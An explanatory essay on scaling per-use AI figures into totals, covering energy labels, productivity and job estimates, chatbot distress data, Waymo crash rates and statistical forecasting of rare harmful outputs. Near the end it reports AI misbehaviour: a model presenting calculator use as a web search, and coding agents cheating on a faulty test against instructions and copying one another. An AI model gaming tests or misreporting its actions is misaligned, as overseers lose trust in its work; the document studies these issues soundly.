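Experiments on AI energy claims have so far tested labels and displays. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 British workers to choose between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Some participants also saw energy grades, F for the five-star chatbot and B for the other. Among those who saw no grades, 4.7% chose the three-star chatbot, compared with 39.3% of those who saw them. Both chatbots ran on the same model, yet people who had picked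 the "efficient" one were less satisfied, with a median score of 5.3 against 6.0. Participants chose which chatbot they used, so differences between the two groups may explain part of that gap.

The grades changed people's choices, but participants could not judge the size of the saving, because the grades B and F look the same whether the difference is a hundredth of a watt-hour or a hundred watt-hours.

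Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, gave people amounts instead. They first surveyed 77 people and found that 88.3% misjudged how much energy chatbots use. That result depends partly on which published figures count as correct. When asked, 48% said a ChatGPT query used five times as much energy as a Google search, and 32% said ten times. The researchers put a search at 0.04 Wh, which makes the ratio nearly ten. With Google's old figure of 0.3 Wh for a search, the query and the search would use about the same amount of energy.

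They then gave 11 people a chatbot with three modes and an energy estimate beside every reply. Over five days, the participants sent 278 prompts, 56% of them in the most efficient mode, and used an estimated 165 Wh. The same prompts would have taken 309 Wh if all had gone to the most powerful mode. The study can't show that the display caused this 47% difference, because nobody used the chatbot without it and some people might have chosen a smaller model anyway. The most powerful mode accounted for about 89% of the energy but less than a quarter of the prompts, so a figure for the typical prompt would have left out nearly all of the electricity.

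Neither experiment compared a per-use figure with a total. In a direct test, one group would see the energy used per prompt and another would see the yearly total for the same use. Both groups would then say whether they supported a limit on AI's energy use. An older seat-belt experiment made a similar comparison between the risk per trip and the risk over a lifetime.

### A short form for stating a cost

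Six entries are enough for most purposes. The example uses Garland and Heneghan's estimate for a university with 20,000 students in 2026.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One model call, including calls by agents |
| Boundary | Servers, cooling, networks and spare machines, without training or manufacture |
| Mean and spread | Mean 0.89 Wh; in the model's reference mix, the median is 0.30 Wh and a tenth of requests use 58% of the energy |
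| Number of uses | 19.4 million calls a year |
| Total | 17.3 MWh a year, with a range of 3.1 to 47.1 |
| Comparison | About 0.9 kWh per student, roughly one washing machine load |

The mean describes this university's calls, which are heavier on average than the reference mix. The comparison should change with the decision. A washing machine load is fine for telling a student how small the amount is, but an energy manager would want the total as a share of the university's electricity use.

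A writer who doesn't know an entry should leave it in and mark it unknown. For Google's median prompt, the mean and the number of prompts would be unknown, so readers couldn't calculate the total. For Altman's figure, the boundary would be unknown too.

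## Estimating effects on jobs from effects on tasks

A paralegal who uses AI to draft a letter in ten minutes instead of fifty saves 80% of the time on that letter. If letters take up 5% of the paralegal's week, the saving is only 4% of the week, and if a lawyer still has to read and sign each one, the firm may send no more letters than before. A large saving per task can therefore add little to output. But a small saving per worker can affect many jobs when there are many workers. A tool that saves 50 million office workers 48 minutes each in a 40-hour week saves only 2% of their time, but that equals the work of a million people. Employers who don't need more work done could cut that many jobs.

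To get from tasks to the whole economy, economists mostly use a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's costs in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. If $5 of every $100 in costs goes on tasks that AI makes 20% cheaper, the same output now costs $99, so TFP rises by about 1%.

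### Three estimates from one formula

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made an early and cautious estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied four numbers:

- AI could speed up or take over 19.9% of the economy's labour tasks, weighted by pay.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those tasks within ten years, a fraction he borrowed from a study of computer vision. That leaves 4.6% of tasks.
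- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of each task, the average from two experiments, one on writing and one on customer support.
- Labour makes up 57% of the cost of such tasks.

The result is 0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57, or about 0.7% over ten years.

In November 2025 Anthropic used the same theorem and got about 1.1% a year, or 11% over ten years. Claude read 100,000 conversations with users and estimated how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. On average, it estimated that a task would take about 90 minutes without AI and that AI cut this time by about 80%. Anthropic weighted each task by working time and pay. It assumed that AI wouldn't affect tasks that didn't appear in the conversations, and that everyone would use AI for the tasks that did within ten years.

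*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the same company, gives three scenarios for 2030. In the "substantial" scenario, AI can help with 30% of the economy's labour tasks and people use it 40% of the time they do those tasks, so 12% of the work involves AI.

| Estimate | Work done with AI | Saving on that work (log) | Labour's share of costs | TFP gain |
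|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 4.6% | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.7% |
| Anthropic, over ten years | 11% | 1.6 | 0.64 | 11% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest, by 2030 | 4% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.7% |
| The same, substantial | 12% | 0.45 | 0.60 | 3.2% |
| The same, extreme | 30% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 14% |

The savings are natural logarithms, except for Acemoglu's, so a 36% fall in cost counts as a saving of 0.45 and an 80% fall counts as 1.6. Anthropic doesn't state the 11% share of work, but its result implies that figure.

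Anthropic's estimate of the gain is 15 times Acemoglu's. Anthropic assumes that 2.4 times as much work is done with AI and that the saving on that work is six times as large, so the saving per task accounts for most of the difference. The saving also accounts for nearly all of the gap between Anthropic's estimate and the substantial scenario, because the share of work done with AI is almost the same in both. The share of work explains more of the differences among the three scenarios, since it rises 7.5-fold from the modest to the extreme while the saving rises less than threefold.

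The 80% saving is hard to defend as an average for the economy. It is Claude's own estimate, it leaves out time people spend checking and correcting the work after the conversation, and people tend to bring Claude the tasks it does well. Anthropic lists trials that found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, as well as trials in which AI slowed people down. Korinek and colleagues start from a log saving of 0.30–0.45, about a quarter of the 1.6 that corresponds to an 80% saving.

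The share of work is also sensitive to small choices. Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise in January with a million conversations and again found a gain of 1.8 percentage points a year in labour productivity, which corresponds to the 1.1% for TFP. But this doesn't independently support the earlier result, because the researchers left out rare tasks using a cut-off they had chosen to reproduce it. Counting every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the gain to about 5 points a year.

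*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) keeps Acemoglu's 19.9% and 57% but drops his limit on profitable use and puts the gain per task at 175.1%. Multiplying these three figures gives about 20% over ten years, 28 times Acemoglu's result. However, 175.1% is a rise in productivity, while the formula uses a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who gets 175.1% more done needs 64% less time per task. Using that saving gives about 7%, or 11% if the change is measured in logarithms.

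All of these figures are for the future. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI can help with 14% of labour tasks and that people use it for a tenth of that work. At a log saving of 0.35, the gain so far would be about 0.3%, which would be hard to detect in national statistics.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose a software team takes ten days to ship a feature, three to write the code and seven to agree on the design, review the code and test it. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the feature takes 7.3 days, so the team can ship 37% more features. Even if coding took no time, the gain would be only 43%. The logarithmic formula gives 0.3 × 2.3 = 0.69, which would mean twice as many features. It overstates the gain because it assumes that a team can partly make up for slow testing by writing more code.

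Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this effect for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely. As a placebo test, they ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

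| Unit of output | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company could truthfully advertise any of these, from a 17-fold increase to a rise of 30%. Releases come closest to what customers receive, but a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose but total use of new apps in the three months after launch did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use.

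Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, based on how the gains shrink. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 when neither can replace the other, and the logarithmic formula is exact when it is 1. Anthropic's January report uses several elasticities between the tasks within each occupation. The gain of 1.8 points a year fell to 0.7–0.9 at an elasticity of 0.5 and rose to 2.2–2.6 at 1.5, where workers can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most.

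Companies can ease a bottleneck in review by having people check less, as one employer did after ordering its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers there and found that pull requests per developer did double, with no rise in the share that the company later reversed. The load on each reviewer also doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers approved about twice as many changes without comment. Having people check less may have been sensible, but reversals reveal only the mistakes that somebody has noticed. A study of one company before and after an order also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the order.

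Science has a similar bottleneck in testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes an AI agent that took two days to suggest an explanation of how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. A London laboratory had spent most of a decade reaching the same explanation. The suggestion would have saved the laboratory years, but somebody would still have had to do the experiments.

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial by Becker and colleagues (2025), experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are nearly two years old, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. But the trial is still a good reason to time the work instead of asking people how long it took.

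### Checking and failed attempts

Time spent checking AI's work limits the time saved, even when AI does the whole job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models AI carrying out a chain of steps, where the only human time needed is for verifying the final output. Suppose a job has five steps that take a worker 12 minutes each. If AI does all five and the worker spends 5 minutes checking each, the job takes 25 minutes instead of 60, a saving of 58%. If the worker checks only the final result, which takes 10 minutes, the saving is 83%.

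But if the result is wrong one time in three and the worker then does the job by hand, the average time becomes 10 + 60 ÷ 3 = 30 minutes, and the saving falls to 50%. That failure rate is realistic. By Claude's own assessment, it succeeded at 67% of tasks in chat conversations and 49% of those that came through other companies' software.

Anthropic's January report multiplied the time saved on each task by the task's success rate. This lowered the estimated gain in labour productivity from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for chat and 1.0 for other software. Also assuming an elasticity of 0.5 lowered the figures to 0.8 and 0.6. The adjustment assumes that a failed attempt saves no time, but in the example above each failure adds ten minutes.

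### From productivity to jobs

Hulten's theorem gives the gain in output, but it can't show how many people will lose their jobs, because the gain is the same whether AI helps a worker or replaces one. In the substantial scenario, TFP would rise by about 3.2% in either case. The effect on jobs depends on two further quantities, the fraction of AI's work that it does without a worker and the number of new tasks that people take on:

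net loss of labour tasks = work done with AI × fraction automated × (1 − new tasks per automated task)

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction automated | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Net loss of labour tasks | 1% | 6.8% | 27% |
| Employment in knowledge work, 2030 | Little change | Down 4% | Down more than 20% |
| Unemployment rate, 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

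The figures for new tasks are assumptions. According to earlier research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half the rate of automation until 2017. Korinek and colleagues use the later rate for the modest scenario and lower rates for the others.

In the substantial scenario, employment in knowledge work falls by less than the loss of tasks might suggest, because a richer economy needs more of the knowledge work that people still do. Falling prices can also protect jobs by raising demand, the same rebound that can cancel an energy saving. Suppose AI lowers the labour needed for a task by 36%. With no extra demand, employers need 36% fewer workers for it. If demand grows by 0.5% for each 1% fall in price, as Korinek and colleagues assume, they need about 20% fewer. If it grows by 1.5% instead,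 they need about 25% more. Economists who reviewed the model disagreed about this, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some doubted whether exposed occupations would shrink at all.

Lost wages could have the opposite effect. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates what the economy can produce but not whether anyone can afford to buy it. If many people lose their incomes and spend less, companies that don't use AI may also lay off workers.

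A national rate can make these changes look small. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so the rise of a tenth of a percentage point in the modest scenario means about 170,000 more people out of work. In the substantial scenario, unemployment rises by less than a percentage point, but by 2030 about 2.5% of all workers, or over 4 million people, have had to leave knowledge work. Most of them have found other jobs by then, so the unemployment rate doesn't count them.

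Averages across workers can leave out even more. In the extreme scenario, workers as a whole earn about as much as they would without AI, but nearly one in five knowledge workers is unemployed. Pay for the remaining knowledge workers is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of actual job losses concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records for millions of American workers from the payroll company ADP. It found a 13% relative decline in employment after late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

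A 13% decline in such a narrow group barely affects the national total. If about 12 million Americans of that age have jobs, and a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, a 13% decline is about 300,000 jobs, or 0.2% of US employment. The 13% is also a relative decline, so part of it could reflect growth in the comparison jobs.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. This doesn't refute the payroll study, because data on the whole workforce would probably not reveal a loss of this size.

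Critics make a stronger objection that something other than AI may have caused the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, technology companies stopped hiring after a pandemic boom, and the decline began before most firms could have used ChatGPT much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, so a general hiring freeze can't explain the result. But a firm that expects a bad year may cut junior programmers before junior staff in other roles, even without AI.

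Evidence from Denmark also suggests caution. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, but chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. The study covers one country and an early period of chatbot use, and an average across all ages could miss a fall in hiring of beginners.

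The disagreement continued into 2026. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) cited the payroll study as evidence that entry-level workers in exposed occupations had already seen weaker employment growth. In September, Korinek and colleagues described the effects in national data as relatively muted and the evidence on starting wages as mixed. They noted that early data could look like this whether AI's effects stay small or become very large.

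AI is probably responsible for some of the decline in junior hiring, but the payroll data alone can't show how much. Comparing firms that adopted AI at different times, with separate figures for new hires and layoffs, would be more informative. If AI is the cause, junior hiring should fall soon after each firm adopts it, in the jobs where the firm uses it most.

### Figures for firms and governments

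A firm deciding whether to buy an AI tool needs to know how much the tool would change its output of finished work, after checking and corrections. A small saving may be enough. If the tool costs $2,400 a year and a developer costs $150,000, it pays for itself by saving 1.6% of the developer's time, as long as the developer can use that time well. If code already waits a week for review, writing it faster will only lengthen the queue, and the firm might gain more by hiring a reviewer. Giving the tool to some teams and not others, then comparing how many features they finish, would measure the change better than counting lines of code or running a survey.

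People who plan training programmes need to know which occupations will lose workers and where those workers can go. Anthropic publishes a measure called observed exposure, which counts a task only if AI can speed it up and people already use AI for it at work. The measure gives more weight to automated use. This makes it a better guide to current pressure on jobs than a list of everything AI could do, although it covers only the use of Claude.

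The number of exposed tasks can still mislead, because some tasks take up much more of the working day than others. Claude covers only two of a data entry worker's nine tasks, but one of them, reading and entering data, takes up most of the day. It covers half of a microbiologist's tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

Past moves between occupations show who may need help. Among unemployed Americans who found new work, 28% of former sales and office workers took a job outside knowledge work, compared with 10% of former managers and professionals. A programme for displaced managers may therefore need to do more than list vacancies.

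The main figures for unemployment insurance are how many people are out of work at once and for how long. In Korinek and colleagues' normal labour market, 0.92% of workers become unemployed each month and 23% of unemployed people find a job, which gives an unemployment rate of 3.8%. If finding a job took twice as long, the rate would rise to about 7.4% with no extra layoffs, so a forecast of jobs lost is not enough to set a budget. According to Gizmodo's *What Happens If AI Causes 25% Unemployment?*, Anthropic's policy framework makes expanded unemployment insurance the priority if unemployment reaches 10%, and proposes replacing income for a large share of the workforce in the worst case.

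Tax policy depends on how total income is divided between wages and returns to capital. Brown (2026) reports in *How AI might reshape the economy* that US output in 2030 would be $33.6 trillion without AI and $44.4 trillion in the extreme scenario. Labour's share would fall from 60% to 45%, so total wages would stay at about $20 trillion while capital income would rise from about $13 trillion to $24 trillion.

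Suppose a government taxes wages at 25% and capital income at 15%. Its revenue would rise from $7.0 trillion to $8.7 trillion but fall from 21% of output to 19.5%. Almost all the added revenue would come from capital, at a time when more people needed support. A treasury that forecast revenue from jobs and wages alone would therefore miss nearly all of the increase.

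## Counting rare harms across many uses

Every chatbot answer uses some electricity, and nearly every task done with AI saves or costs somebody some time. Dangerous advice and injuries from driverless cars follow a different pattern, because almost every use does no harm and a few do a great deal. The per-use figure for such a harm is a probability, *p*, and *n* uses give two different totals:

expected number of harms = *n* × *p*

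chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In the second formula, 1 − *p* is the chance that one use is harmless, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* uses are harmless. This assumes that the uses are independent, meaning that harm in one use doesn't change the chance of harm in another. The table applies both formulas to a harm that happens once in a million uses.

| Uses | Expected harms | Chance of at least one |
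|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

With a million uses, the expected number of harms is one, but there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. In a footnote about this same case in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) treat the expected number, 1, as the chance of at least one harmful output, which is 0.63. The product *n* × *p* is close to that chance only when the product is small, as in the first two rows.

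For harms that add up, such as injuries, the expected number is the better total. The chance of at least one occurrence matters more when the first would be a disaster. That chance is not very informative for a popular service, because it is already almost 100% at ten million uses, while the expected number grows another hundredfold by a billion.

If a developer runs *N* independent tests without a failure, the probability of harm per use, *p*, could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *N*, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A million tests without a failure therefore can't rule out 3,000 harms in a billion uses.

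### One car trip or 40,000

People may react differently to a risk stated for one use than to the same risk stated for many uses. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, tested this when few American motorists wore seat belts. They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. An average American would make about 40,000 trips over 50 years, which gives a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

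The researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them to read either the single-trip or the lifetime probabilities. Of those who read the single-trip figures, 10% thought the information would change how often they wore a seat belt. Of those who read the lifetime figures, 39% expected to wear one more often. In the first group, 54% supported a law requiring seat belts or air bags, compared with 78% in the second. After everyone had seen both versions, 80% found the lifetime argument more convincing.

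The numbers alone may not explain these differences, because each group also read an argument based on its figures. One group read that seat belts were "just not necessary" and the other that they were "quite important". Slovic and colleagues measured intentions, and they doubted that the effect would last, since every safe trip rewards a driver for not buckling up.

Fastening a seat belt also takes time on every trip. If it takes five seconds, that adds up to about 56 hours over a lifetime of 40,000 trips. It is fair to compare five seconds with the risk of one trip, or 56 hours with the risk over a lifetime, and both comparisons should lead to the same decision. Comparing five seconds with the lifetime risk would make the belt look 40,000 times better than it is.

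A safety official has to consider the whole country. Americans made about 163 billion car trips a year, so one fatal trip in 3.5 million meant about 47,000 fatal trips a year. Slovic and colleagues suggest that this difference in perspective explains much of the frustration between officials and motorists, who each had some reason to think they were right.

### Distress in chats and harm from chatbots

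OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week, as The Decoder calculated. With today's 1.2 billion users, the same share would be 1.8 million people, though the share may have changed.

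These are people who told a chatbot about their distress, which is different from people whom a chatbot harmed. OpenAI points out that emotional distress exists in every society, so any service this large will have many distressed users. Some of them would have felt the same without ChatGPT, some may have found help through it, and it may have made others worse. To estimate the harm, we need a difference between two rates:

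harms caused = people × (rate of bad outcomes with the chatbot − rate without it)

Suppose that 1% of the 1.2 million people would need emergency care within a month if they had no chatbot. Using one would prevent 1,200 emergencies if it lowered the rate to 0.9%, and cause 1,200 if it raised the rate to 1.1%. The count of 1.2 million would be the same in both cases.

The rate without the chatbot has to come from a comparison group of people who don't use one but are similar in age, country, mental health history and current distress. The average non-user would be a poor comparison, because lonely or distressed people may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. A randomised study would be more convincing. A developer introducing a new safeguard in stages could choose at random who gets it first, and researchers could, with users' consent, compare later emergency care in the two groups. That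 would measure the effect of the safeguard, though not of the chatbot as a whole.

Even the count of people in distress is uncertain, because a small error rate can greatly distort the count of something rare. Suppose that 800,000 of 800 million users show these signs. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else would flag about 640,000 people correctly and 560,000 by mistake. The reported share would be 0.15%, but the true share would be 0.10%. OpenAI warns of false positives and says its estimates may change materially.

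Many of the same people probably appear in more than one week, so multiplying 1.2 million by 52 doesn't give the number of people per year. OpenAI found that its new model responded as intended in 91% of test conversations about self-harm, but it chose those conversations for their difficulty, so the result doesn't mean that the model failed 9% of distressed users. The company reports that such failures in real use fell by 65%, but it doesn't say how many remain.

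### Waymo's crashes per mile and in total

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. The table gives its record through June 2026, with totals calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

| | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 3.77 |
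| Injury crashes in 271.3 million miles | About 182 | About 1,023 |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 |

Waymo's cars have been in more than 180 injury crashes, 841 fewer than human drivers would have been in, so a critic and the company can both cite accurate figures. Waymo reported in an earlier update that its cars drove 4 million miles a week. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that means nearly three a week, so there will always be a recent one to report.

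The total also grows when safety stays the same. By the end of March, Waymo (2026) had covered 220 million miles, again with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. At 0.67 crashes per million miles, that would be about 147 crashes, so the total rose by roughly 35 in three months because the cars drove more miles. Waymo therefore asks readers to look at rates instead of counts, which is right for judging how well its cars drive.

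A city that wants fewer injuries also needs to know which trips the taxis replace. The figure of 841 prevented crashes is based on the assumption that a person would otherwise have driven all of those miles. But some passengers would have taken a train or stayed at home, and the taxis also drive empty between rides. Since Waymo's crash rate is about 18% of the human one, its cars reduce injury crashes if they replace more than about 18 miles of human driving for every 100 they drive. They probably do, but the true reduction is likely smaller than 841.

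The human rate also depends on some choices. Waymo raises it to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it compares Waymo with current traffic, not with a sober driver in a new car. The advantage also varies by city, from 65% fewer injury crashes in Los Angeles to 90% fewer in San Francisco, where the human rate is much higher. None of this changes the conclusion that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver where they operate, but the 82% figure may not hold in a new city, especially a snowy one.

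Counts of all crashes, including trivial ones, are harder to compare. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, it estimates that only 22% were serious enough that a human driver would probably have had to report them to the police. Comparing all 736 with police records for human drivers would make the automated vehicles look several times worse than they were.

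### Forecasting failures too rare for a test to find

Waymo could measure its crash rate because it had driven hundreds of millions of miles. A developer needs an estimate before release, when it may have tested a chatbot on thousands of prompts and the public will send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test prompt by measuring how likely the model is to misbehave, even if it never does so in the test. They then apply extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record. The method has four steps:

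1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability *q* that the model gives the harmful answer.
2. Convert *q* to a score, −ln(−ln *q*), which rises as *q* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line through these points and extend it to rarer prompts.

A straight line on this scale means that −ln *q* shrinks by the same factor each time the prompts become ten times rarer. In this invented example, −ln *q* halves each time, and the developer has tested 1,000 prompts.

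| How rare the prompt is | −ln *q* | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 1 in 490 million | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 1 in 150 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 12 | Forecast |

The developer would almost certainly see no harmful answers in the test, but among 100,000 prompts from the public it should expect about one with a one-in-twelve chance of producing a harmful answer. The chance of at least one harmful answer overall is then 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…(1 − *q*ₙ), the earlier formula with a separate probability for each prompt.

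Jones and colleagues tried this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their tests of this kind, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% of the time for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

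The forecasts never extended to more than a thousand times the size of the test set, and a service with billions of prompts would need a longer extrapolation. The test prompts and the later prompts also came from the same source. Real users may ask different things, and attackers change their prompts when one fails.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the method can do badly on real prompts. They used toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. One cause is that a rare kind of prompt may be missing from the test set. If one prompt in 100 million leads a model to comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably not include one, but ten billion prompts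 from the public will include about a hundred. A line drawn through the other prompts cannot reveal them. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its worst failures lie closer to the line.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed for the first step. Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repetition takes tens of thousands of answers, so they alter a copy of the model to give harmful answers more often and then correct for the alteration. If the copy gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original would, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of one. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. They also found that harmless-looking wording changes can shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, rewording raised a model's estimated chance of a harmful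 answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. A single value of *p* for a type of request can therefore be badly wrong.

OpenAI tests new models on real prompts instead of invented ones. It takes past conversations, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 in predicting how often its models would misbehave. The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), reports that for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it did better where rates changed a lot. In the worst case, the real rate was 21 times the forecast.

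The method also can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT handled 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, so at that volume behaviour just below the limit would occur about 12,500 times a day. OpenAI says developers still need tests that search deliberately for rare failures.

Such searches find failures but don't usually show how common they are. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) try to do both by moving towards a rare failure in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce a fairly long answer, a tenth of those a very long one, and a tenth of those an endless one, then one prompt in a thousand produces an endless answer. They can estimate such probabilities with as few as 200 prompts. But an algorithm generates the prompts, which don't resemble what real users write, so the researchers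 warn against reading the results as rates in real use. Multiplying the results by the number of messages people send would give a meaningless total.

### When one failure makes others more likely

OpenAI's figures on distress show that uses of a chatbot can be far from independent. The company estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and users sent an average of about 26 messages a week in 2025. If the messages with such signs were spread randomly among users, 1.3% of users would send at least one in a week, nearly nine times the 0.15% that OpenAI reports. Part of the gap exists because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure doesn't, but most of it is probably because a person in distress sends many such messages.

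Harms can also cluster because every copy of a model has the same flaws. Suppose two systems each have a million uses and an average risk of one in a million per use. In the first, harms occur independently. In the second, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its new version contains a flaw that would harm one use in 1,000.

| | Independent harms | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk per use | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
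| Expected harms | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 0.1% |
| Number of harms if any occur | Usually 1 or 2 | About 1,000 |

The expected number is the same because *n* × *p* doesn't require independence, as long as *p* is the true average. The second formula assumes independence, so here it would give 63% for a system whose real chance of any harm is 0.1%. The larger danger is that a developer that has released ten faultless versions will estimate *p* as almost zero. Those versions might have handled billions of uses, but they count as only ten trials when estimating the chance of a shared flaw.

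In a milder case, GPT-5.1 often used its web browser as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking", and it was the most common misbehaviour in the company's study. A flaw like this arrives with a new version and can affect all its users at once, as a faulty software update could affect every car in a driverless fleet. Releasing a version to a few users first limits the damage. In the example above, a trial with 1% of the uses would cause about ten harms if the flaw existed, which would probably be enough for the developer to notice it before the other 990 occurred.

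Agents that work together add another kind of dependence, because they can copy one another. If each harmful act leads to *R* more on average, and *R* is below 1, then:

expected harms = *n* × *p* ÷ (1 − *R*)

An *R* of 0.5 doubles the total and an *R* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If *R* is 1 or more, the behaviour can keep spreading until it runs out of agents to reach.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured such copying in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code only to pass that test, and agents could report the fault instead.

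When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those whose record showed an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Multiplying the 7% by the number of agents in a team could therefore underestimate how many cheat by a factor of 13. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

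Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One agent always cheated, 64 were always honest, and the other 191 were free to do either. In teams of the same size with nothing to copy, only 2 of 159 agents cheated. At that rate, two or three of the 191 would have cheated. Instead, the share of the 191 that cheated rose over three rounds from 11% to 30%, or about 57 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain the whole rise, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail the test.

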